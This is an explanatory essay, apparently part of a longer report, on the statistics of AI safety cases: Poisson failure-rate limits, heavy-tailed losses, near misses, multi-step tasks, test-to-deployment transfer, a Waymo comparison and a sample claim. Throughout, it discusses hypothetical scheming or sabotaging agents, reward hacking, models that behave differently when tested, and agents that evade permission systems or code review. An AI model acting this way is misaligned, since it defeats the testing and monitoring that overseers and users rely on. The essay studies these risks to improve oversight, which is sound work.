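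Rate and severity may also depend on each other, as *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025) points out. Suppose half of an agent's customers give it narrow permissions and have one failure a year, costing $1,000. The other half give it broad permissions and have three failures a year, costing $3,000 each. Multiplying the average of the two rates by the average of the two costs gives an expected annual loss of $4,000 per customer, but the correct figure is $5,000.

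### When the average loss is unknown

Testers who see many failures can measure the rate well and still know little about the mean loss. This happens when severity is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A standard example is the Pareto distribution:

P(Z > z) = (m/z)^α, for z ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α is the tail exponent, which is lower when extreme losses are more common. The mean loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

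Suppose m is $1,000 and α is 1.1. Half of all losses are then below $1,900, but the mean loss is $11,000, and the largest 1 in 10,000 losses account for 43% of the expected total. A tester who has seen 100 failures knows the failure rate to within about 20%. But 99% of samples that size include none of the largest 1 in 10,000 losses, and the average loss across those samples is about $6,200 instead of $11,000.

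Fitting a Pareto curve to the 100 losses does not solve the problem, because the estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.11 and could easily come out at 1.3 or 0.9. The mean loss would be $4,300 at 1.3 and infinite at 0.9.

For nuclear accidents too, the frequency is much easier to summarise than the damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports the number of events per reactor-year in each region from 1980 to 2014, with Poisson standard errors. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an expected cost of $170 billion for the 2011 Fukushima disaster and a Pareto exponent of 0.4 for nuclear accidents. With an exponent that low, the largest accident typically accounts for about 60% of all damage, however many accidents there have been. The analysis concludes that the very largest accidents are outliers even for a distribution with such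 a heavy tail.

Real losses have a ceiling, because there is only so much to lose. But with an exponent of 0.4, the mean depends mostly on where the analyst puts that ceiling, and counting accidents does not help to locate it. Raising the ceiling tenfold makes the mean about four times as large.

Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a mathematical model, not loss data, to show how random fluctuations near a critical threshold could produce heavy-tailed damage. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that insurers have no systematic claims history for AI agents, so it takes its loss severities from scenarios and uses losses in other fields, such as cyber insurance, only to check their scale.

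### Estimating losses from imagined events

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation for producing such scenarios regularly. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They intend the method to move catastrophes from the third group to the second.

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, preferably including a point at which somebody could have prevented it.

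2. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost on average. They also update their estimates for events that have really happened.

3. The agency multiplies each rate by the average loss and adds up the results. It publishes the total with the story, then starts on another.

The idea comes partly from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. An analyst who considers only past events would leave out such a loss. If underwriters expect a catastrophe once in 1,000 years with an average loss of $100 billion, leaving it out understates the expected loss by $100 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and another to price them, so that the underwriters can give a vivid but implausible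 story a very low rate.

The weakest part of the method is probably the severity estimate. The model assumes that underwriters' errors average out to zero, so they make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Yet Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against reality, so a bias that all the underwriters share could persist through every round. The proofs also assume that losses have a finite mean and a moment-generating function, which a Pareto distribution lacks. The most heavy-tailed losses may have no finite average to multiply by the rate.

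The underwriters may also disagree about the structure of the scenarios, not only the values of the main parameters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that experts on catastrophic AI risk dispute both.

The model also simplifies by assuming Poisson arrivals. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this assumption may suit a scheming AI, which would avoid revealing when it was likely to act. They also accept that attacks may cluster after someone discovers an exploit, and that a misaligned system may prefer harms nobody has imagined. Publishing a scenario could then push the system towards a different one, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

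Finally, the model is risk-neutral, which makes a guaranteed loss of $1 billion equivalent to a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. A government could reasonably consider the second much worse, especially if the country could not recover from the larger loss.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

Some catastrophes would end the process that testers want to count. A company that its own agent bankrupts will give the agent no more tasks, and human extinction would end every process of interest. The number of such events can only be 0 or 1, so nobody can observe how often they happen in the long run. A safety case needs the probability of a first event instead. If the risk in period i, given survival until then, is h_i, this probability is

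1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)···(1 − h_n)

A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 0.2%. Even a perfect estimate of this year's risk is not enough to determine which case applies, because it would be 0.1% in both.

The compound Poisson model can also count the same loss more than once. If the expected number of bankrupting failures is 3, the model's expected loss includes three bankruptcies. But the company can go bankrupt only once, and the probability that it does is 95%.

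A clean history is also weaker evidence of safety from terminal events than from others. If an event would leave nobody to keep records, any record that people can read will show no such event, however high the risk was. Analysts can estimate the risk of bankruptcy by looking at other companies, including those that failed, but they have no such comparison for extinction. Testers can still count how often an agent attempts something dangerous in an isolated environment that stops it before it does harm, but they then need separate evidence about how often an attempt would succeed.

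Giving extinction an infinite loss would not help, because every system with any chance of causing it would then have the same infinite expected loss, whether the chance was one in ten or one in a trillion. Carpenter and colleagues warn against letting a single imagined end of the world decide policy in this way. A safety case could instead set a maximum tolerable probability of a first event. This avoids assigning a value to the loss, but somebody still has to choose the maximum.

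### Minor failures as warnings

Minor failures are more common than catastrophes, so testers might treat them as precursors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations collect near misses and use them as evidence about the health of the whole system around a model. This is sensible for finding faults, but estimating the rate of catastrophes from near misses also requires knowing the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

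Suppose an agent tries to delete a company's backups 200 times in a million tasks, and a permission system blocks every attempt. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of attempts could get through, or 3 successful deletions per million tasks. Testers would get the same limit if they knew only that no backups were lost in those million tasks.

The 200 attempts become useful if the testers have other evidence about the permission system. If they send it 30,000 deletion requests directly and it blocks them all, the upper limit on the share that gets through falls to 1 in 10,000. The upper limit on attempts is 225 per million tasks, so the limit on successful deletions is about 1 in 44 million tasks. Because this combines two 95% limits, it holds with at least 90% confidence. To support the same claim by counting only lost backups, the testers would need about 100 million tasks with none lost.

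Like planted failures, the 30,000 requests are a poor substitute for the agent's own attempts if those are harder to catch, for instance because the agent looks for a way around the permission system. Installing a more capable model can also change the probability that a near miss escalates, even if near misses remain equally common.

Anthropic faced this difficulty with Mythos Preview. During training, its staff saw some reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. This loosely resembled the later reckless behaviour, but they could not tell how it would carry over to real use. Their automated tests also imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly, so they did not get a clear sense of how severe the problem could be.

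Pooling different kinds of minor failure can hide a growing danger. Suppose that in a million tasks, one version of an agent garbles 190 dates and tries to delete backups 10 times. In another million, the next version garbles 95 dates and tries to delete backups 20 times. The total falls from 200 to 115, but the risk to the backups doubles if each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Testers who want to use precursors should count each kind separately and explain how it could lead to the catastrophe in question.

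### Catastrophes that take several steps

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes fault trees, diagrams that break an event down into causes joined by OR and AND gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add up. At an AND gate, every cause is necessary, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Adding up failures suits an OR gate, but some of the most feared catastrophes, such as an agent setting itself up on outside servers, would require several steps joined by an AND gate.

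Evaluators often test such a task one milestone at a time, starting the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and recording whether the agent gets past it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators can conclude if the agent never succeeds. The answer depends on how much progress an unsuccessful attempt erases.

In a 2024 evaluation with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. A reanalysis of these results estimated how many attempts a model could make while its chance of completing the whole task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Each attempt is one try at one milestone.

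1. If the agent passes each milestone with probability p, the chance of 40 unsuccessful runs is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%, the highest common value that the record does not exclude. Among unequal probabilities that the record allows, none has a larger product.

2. If every unsuccessful attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so the probability of completion is at most (B − 3) · p^4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

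3. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. With p at 8.8%, the probability of completion is 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so the record supports only 10.

A computer-assisted proof raises the figure for full reset from 169 to 185, but the figure for retained progress is exact. With the same 8.8% chance at each milestone, an agent that kept its progress would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 attempts.

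The difference grows with the number of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that showing the chance of completion within a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 1,200 unsuccessful test runs if progress resets between attempts, and about 16 million if it does not. Real tasks may fall between these extremes. For example, an agent that loses its connection may have to log in again but still have the account it created yesterday. Evaluators therefore need to check what persists between attempts, such as files, passwords and accounts, before they estimate the risk from test runs that were all unsuccessful.

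Both calculations also require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the tested value, whatever has happened earlier in the same campaign of attempts. Limiting the average chance is not enough, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show using an example with two milestones, retained progress and a hidden condition that holds with probability r. Every attempt in the campaign succeeds if the condition holds and fails otherwise.

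Two milestones may depend on the same condition, so that an agent passes both if it holds and neither if it doesn't. A leaked administrator password that opens both of a company's systems could have this effect. If the agent passes each milestone with probability r in separate tests from a fresh start, it will also pass both in two consecutive attempts with probability r, because passing the first means that the second attempt will succeed too. Multiplying the two test results would give r². If r is 1%, the risk is therefore 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

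With four milestones and the same kind of hidden condition, the 40 unsuccessful runs rule out only completion probabilities above 8.8%. Under the 1% limit, they would then not justify any campaign long enough to finish the task. If the steps may depend on one another in any way, testing them separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole task.

The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route, and that the prepared states resemble those it would reach on its own. The 40 runs do not test these assumptions.

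### Counting within a narrow class

The best defense of counting is to count only a narrow class of serious events, such as "the agent permanently deletes a customer's only copy of its data". This excludes minor failures like garbled dates, and the marking result for Poisson counts still applies to the serious ones. Evaluators can also define the event as completion of the whole task. They then don't have to multiply the probabilities of separate steps, but they need many more trials of the full task.

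Failures within the class can differ in severity, but an upper limit on their rate is enough if the safety case treats all of them as unacceptable. If the safety case instead makes a claim about expected loss, a ceiling on the loss from each failure helps. Suppose an agent's only possible harm is to waste money, and its bank blocks spending above $10,000 per task. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 100,000, so the expected loss is at most 30 cents per task. The testers don't need to know how severity is distributed, but they need evidence that the bank will enforce the ceiling.

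One test can cover several classes of serious failure. If none of them occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit of 3/n applies to their combined rate. Without further evidence about how that rate divides between the classes, a cautious tester has to assume that every failure would cause as much loss as one from the worst class.

A narrow definition of failure leaves out the kinds of failure that nobody thought of when writing it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by sorting failures into kinds and putting an upper limit on the probability that the next run will produce a kind not yet seen. This is similar to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a species the naturalist has not yet seen.

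Their method works like a set of bets. For each possible value u of this probability, an imaginary gambler bets that new kinds appear less often than u. The gambler gains a little on every run without a new kind and loses when one appears. If the true probability were u or higher, large winnings would be unlikely, so the method rules out u once the winnings are large enough. The resulting upper limit remains valid even if developers check it after every run and stop when they like the result, which would invalidate an ordinary limit. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than limits based on the Good–Turing estimator.

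The limit concerns how likely a new kind of failure is, not how bad it would be. A limit of 1 in 10,000 could still allow 100,000 failures of unseen kinds in a billion uses if nobody fixed them as they appeared. The limit also depends on how developers sort failures into kinds. If "deletes data" is a single kind and the agent deleted a temporary file in testing, later deleting a hospital's records would not count as a new kind of failure. Developers can prevent this by including severity in the definition of each kind.

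## Using a counted failure rate in a safety case

Suppose testers have defined a narrow class of serious failures, checked their grader and obtained a valid upper limit on the failure rate. That limit applies to the version of the system they tested, on the test's tasks and under its conditions. Premise 5 is that the limit also holds in deployment, which the Poisson formula cannot establish.

### What links a test to deployment

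Random sampling is the simplest way to link test results to deployment. If testers could draw tasks at random from those the system will receive, and ran the same system under the same conditions, deployment would be a larger sample from the same population. Testers can't draw from tasks that users have not yet sent, so they usually draw from a log of past use. The limit on the failure rate then applies to deployment only to the extent that future use resembles the log.

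A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest change to allow for. Suppose an agent completes 300,000 test tasks without deleting any data it should have kept, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. One tenth of the tasks involved managing servers, and this share grows to four tenths after release. A test with no failures allows up to 3 expected failures. In the worst case, all 3 fall among the 30,000 server tasks, giving those tasks a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With four tenths of the work at that rate, the limit for deployment is 4 in 100,000. In general, after a test with no failures, testers have to multiply the limit by the largest factor by which any kind of task's share has grown. If a kind of task never appeared in the test, the test puts no limit on its failure rate.

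This correction assumes that the failure rate for each kind of task stays the same, which is unrealistic when users are trying to cause failures. Attackers look for the rare prompts that work and share them, so a failure-rate limit estimated from ordinary use covers only ordinary users. The developer needs a separate argument about attackers, such as how quickly it would notice and block a published attack.

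A limit on the failure rate applies only to the version tested, so it doesn't carry over to updates. Retesting every monthly release also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version whose failure rate is exactly at the 95% limit has a 5% chance of passing the test with no failures. If twelve such versions were tested in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is 46%.

New tools can allow failures that were impossible in testing. An agent without access to a company's backups cannot delete them, so 100,000 clean trials without access are no evidence about whether it will delete them when a customer grants access.

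One flaw may also make many copies of a model fail at the same time. Suppose a flaw makes an agent delete files on every task it performs on 29 February. Averaged over four years, it fails on about 1 task in 1,461. But a test in March would miss the flaw, and every copy would fail on the same day, possibly deleting more files than staff could restore.

If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in the two, its failure rate in testing may have no relation to its failure rate in deployment.

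OpenAI has tried to measure how well failure rates estimated before a model's release predict those in real use. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and uses the frequency of bad replies as the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's frequencies in 8 of 11 comparisons. They were also more accurate than forecasts from deliberately challenging prompts in all four comparisons. The results were more mixed when misbehaviour whose frequency had changed little was included. According to a summary by gmagazine, the median error was a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors were near a factor of 10. Models also took the simulated conversations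 for tests about as often as they did real ones, which was not true of traditional evaluations.

This is encouraging evidence for premise 5, but only for misbehaviour common enough to count after release. A cautious developer could multiply an upper limit by ten to allow for the largest errors. That would still assume that one-in-a-billion failure rates carry over as well as one-in-10,000 rates, which nobody has checked.

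Calculating a limit can be useful even when conditions are sure to change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor recommends checking whether a claim would hold if nothing changed. If the evidence is too weak even then, the claim is far too optimistic.

### The naïve safety case

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes a naïve safety case for a coding assistant that a company will release if it passes 1,000 tests, after which people will use it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant never deliberately writes insecure code, while a misaligned one is assumed to have a 1% chance of doing so on each task. With even starting odds, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment to 0.99^1000 to 1, or about 1 to 23,000.

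This result depends mainly on the assumption that a misaligned assistant would misbehave on 1% of the tests. The starting odds matter much less. A company that began 99% sure its assistant was misaligned would still end with a probability of about 1 in 230. The table keeps the even odds and changes only the 1% figure.

| Chance of insecure code per task, if misaligned | Probability of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests | Expected insecure programs in 10,000 uses | Probability of at least one |
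|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.004 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 0.03% | 43% | 1.3 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 48% | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |

A thousand clean tests practically rule out an assistant that misbehaves often, but give almost no evidence about one that misbehaves rarely. They do limit the total harm, since the expected number of insecure programs is at most 2.8 whatever the fixed chance per task. The paper similarly concludes that when models cannot tell tests from deployment, testing has a substantial chance of catching a misaligned one and limits how much an undetected one misbehaves. This may be good enough for security bugs that somebody can fix. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the last column matters more, and the 40% there is not reassuring.

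Even the limit of 2.8 depends on how the company chose its tests. Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code only on tasks that involve passwords, which make up 1% of real use. Its average failure rate is still 1%, but if the test suite contains no password tasks, every misaligned assistant passes. Passing therefore leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%, and the expected number of insecure programs is 50. Drawing the tests at random from real tasks would make the original calculation valid again.

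### Probabilities in published safety cases

Early writers on AI safety cases did not expect testing to rule out rare catastrophes. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) want a safety case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. They note that deployment usually involves many more inputs than testing, so an input that causes a disaster may be too rare to appear in a test but still appear in use. They regard this as a fundamental barrier to showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely.

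An alternative is fault tolerance, which means designing a system so that a single failure cannot cause a disaster. For example, a car's brake cable may snap so rarely that no test reveals the problem, but it will eventually snap in some of the cars sold, so designers give each wheel its own brakes. In the proposed AI version, other models supervise an agent, and three models have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe.

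Testers can still usefully count how often each model fails, but as with a model and a single monitor, they can multiply the rates only if the failures are independent. Clymer and colleagues want developers to monitor the independent failures and then rule out shared causes one by one, such as similar training data or an attack that works on all three models. They acknowledge that it is hard to know whether the list of shared causes is complete. They also recommend releasing systems in stages, which would let developers notice a gradual rise in independent failures, although failures with a shared cause could occur without that warning.

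*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) gives a worked example about a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

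Barrett and colleagues divide the 1 in 10,000 between causes:

- 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice
- 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's mistakes
- 1 in 40,000 for harm from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the company's

The 1 in 40,000 figure applies to the whole three-month deployment, not to a single task. If the agent made 10,000 code changes in that time, the figure would correspond to 1 in 400 million per change. By the rule of three, RobotCorp would need 1.2 billion harmless changes to show this by counting.

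Barrett and colleagues do not try to show it that way, and so far they offer little evidence of any other kind. They mark the evidence for their new checks on the agent's code as "to be gathered", and they note in their list of objections that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed confidence in it. The division is also unfinished. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' software or through RobotCorp's other systems, but they assign the full 1 in 40,000 to the software alone. These numbers are therefore targets, and Barrett and colleagues are open about this. The decision they imagine is whether to pay for more safety work, not whether to deploy the agent.

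Counting could help with that work if RobotCorp tested its safeguards. The example includes a plan to plant harmful changes and measure the fraction that code review catches, but it does not yet set a required figure. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once in three months. If review misses fewer than 1 in 400 harmful changes, and the robot's physical limits fail to contain fewer than 1 in 100 of those missed, the chance of harm is below 1 in 40,000. RobotCorp could support these figures if review caught all of 1,200 planted changes and the physical limits contained all of 300 faults. Keeping the same bound for ten sabotage attempts would require ten times as many planted changes. The calculation also requires that the planted changes be as hard to find as the agent's own, and that changes missed by review be no harder to contain than the tested faults.

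The example also shows why a safety claim may not carry over from a developer to its customers. RobotCorp starts from a safety case by Google DeepMind, which argues that the model's scheming could not cause severe harm inside Google. That argument depends on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp does not get with the model. It also concerns much larger harms, which Barrett and colleagues interpret as losses above $1 billion. They recommend that developers give customers a list of the conditions under which a safety claim holds. RobotCorp's own claim applies to a stated model version, set of permissions and surrounding software. If any of these change, the agent may propose code but may not add it to the product until the agent passes the tests again.

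*Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws on established safety engineering, and its main criticism of AI safety cases is that they treat a system as safe because testers found nothing wrong just before release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument that they are safe. In a conventional safety case, engineers identify hazards, eliminate or reduce them, and continue this work until the system goes out of service. Some risk always remains, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. In Britain, the usual standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop reducing risk when further improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth.

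The critique finds that most AI safety cases argue qualitatively, and it accepts this as a legitimate method. It expects many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with advanced AI, and it does not ask for more failure rates. But its main complaint matters for premise 5. A clean test does not explain why failures are rare, so it cannot show which changes would make them common. If failures are rare because the agent has no permission to delete backups, then changing its permissions would clearly invalidate the claim.

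Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are practically unlimited. This is overstated as an objection to statistics, since a random sample of prompts from a log gives a valid limit on the failure rate in that log, however large the log is. The objection is much more convincing against claims about inputs that no log contains. Navaie also treats aviation's one-in-a-billion target as only an analogy, since AI lacks the historical failure rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would give such a number a clear meaning.

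### Why driverless cars are easier to count

Driverless cars come much closer to meeting these requirements. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's published rates imply about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

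Rare failures are easier to judge when there is a known rate to compare them with. Waymo, for example, treats its crash counts as Poisson, which gives a 95% interval of 157 to 212 for the expected number of injury crashes and 0.6 to 8.8 for serious crashes. Three serious crashes give only a rough estimate of Waymo's own rate, but even the upper end of the interval is far below the 58 expected at the comparison rate.

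That comparison depends heavily on where the cars drive. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Applied to Waymo's whole mileage, the Phoenix figure would give 529 expected human crashes, and the San Francisco figure would give 1,820. Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each small area by the miles its own cars drive there. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same approach at 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. AI testers need the same kind of reweighting when the mix of tasks changes, although Waymo applies it to the benchmark rather than to its own failure rate.

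Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. It also has to correct the human crash figures, because drivers never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently checked the general result, using crash reports from several companies for 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than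 the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Even these data leave some of the earlier problems unsolved. Waymo combines crashes from many software versions because each version alone would have too few miles. It also says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that driverless cars were safe enough, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo has now driven nearly all of the 275 million miles that a classical test of the death rate requires, but it did so by carrying passengers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, only about three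 deaths would be expected over that distance.

Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash counts, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. After release, it uses the counts to check whether its process works.

AI developers lack most of these advantages when the feared failure is sabotage. Crashes are hard to hide and companies must report them, whereas sabotage may go unnoticed. There is also no established rate of human sabotage per coding task to compare against. Above all, Waymo could collect its evidence in service because society already tolerates some car crashes, but AI developers cannot let catastrophes happen in order to measure their rate. The approach could work for smaller harms, such as wrongly deleted files. A company could count how many its agents delete per completed task and compare that rate with human engineers' rate on the same kinds of task.

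### A sample claim

The claim below is for an imaginary coding agent, and all the figures are invented. A company wants to release the agent to a small group of randomly chosen customers, for whom it will complete 10,000 tasks in three months.

| Part of the claim | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent issues a command that would permanently delete customer data outside its task. Testers count the command whatever the agent intended, and whether or not a safeguard would block it. |
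| Unit of exposure | One completed task. The claim covers 10,000 tasks from users who are not trying to cause a deletion. |
| Sampling rule | Testers fixed the number of trials at 100,000 in advance, drew the tasks at random from requests to the previous version, and ran each task once. |
| Grader error | Testers secretly planted 300 such commands, and the grader and reviewers together caught them all. Reviewers read every other flagged transcript and found no real events. |
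| Independence checks | Every task began in a clean environment. Testers divided the tasks evenly between ten randomly drawn customer configurations and compared the number of failed tool calls in each. |
| Limit | The agent issues at most 7.1 such commands per 100,000 tasks, with at least 90% confidence. |
| Conditions that void the claim | The developer changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions; a new kind of task appears, or an existing kind more than doubles its share; somebody publishes a prompt that causes deletions; evidence emerges that the model behaves differently in tests; or the agent issues three such commands during the release. |

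The limit comes from four steps.

1. With no events and fully independent trials, the limit would be 3.0 expected events in the test. The testers allow the failure rate to vary between configurations with a standard deviation as large as its mean. Under the gamma model, with ten configurations, this raises the limit to 3.5.

2. Failed tool calls give some support for that allowance. They averaged 200 per configuration with a standard deviation of 60, of which chance would explain about 14. The underlying rate therefore varied by about 29% of its mean, well within the allowance, although deletions might vary more than failed tool calls.

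3. Because the grader and reviewers caught all 300 planted commands, the testers can claim that they catch at least 99% of real ones. This barely changes the limit.

4. The claim allows any kind of task to double its share, so the testers double the limit, which gives 7.1 per 100,000 tasks. It combines two 95% limits, one on the events and one on the grader, so the confidence is at least 90%.

The threshold of three commands comes from the same limit. At 7.1 commands per 100,000 tasks, the agent would issue three or more in 10,000 tasks only about 3.5% of the time, so a third command would be good evidence that the limit no longer holds.

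This claim is not enough to justify the release if even one deletion is unacceptable, because at the limit, the chance of at least one such command in 10,000 tasks is 51%. The company also needs a safeguard, such as a permission system that checks every deletion. If the system blocks all 3,000 commands in a realistic test, at most 1 in 1,000 should get through. The chance that the agent deletes customer data during the release is then below about 1 in 1,400, with at least 85% confidence, since the calculation now combines three limits.

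The company would have to test the permission system on about 85,000 commands to reach a target of 1 in 40,000, like the one for RobotCorp. A computer could run that many quickly. It would be much harder to show that the test commands resemble those the agent would issue, and that whatever leads the agent to issue such a command would not also disable the permission system.
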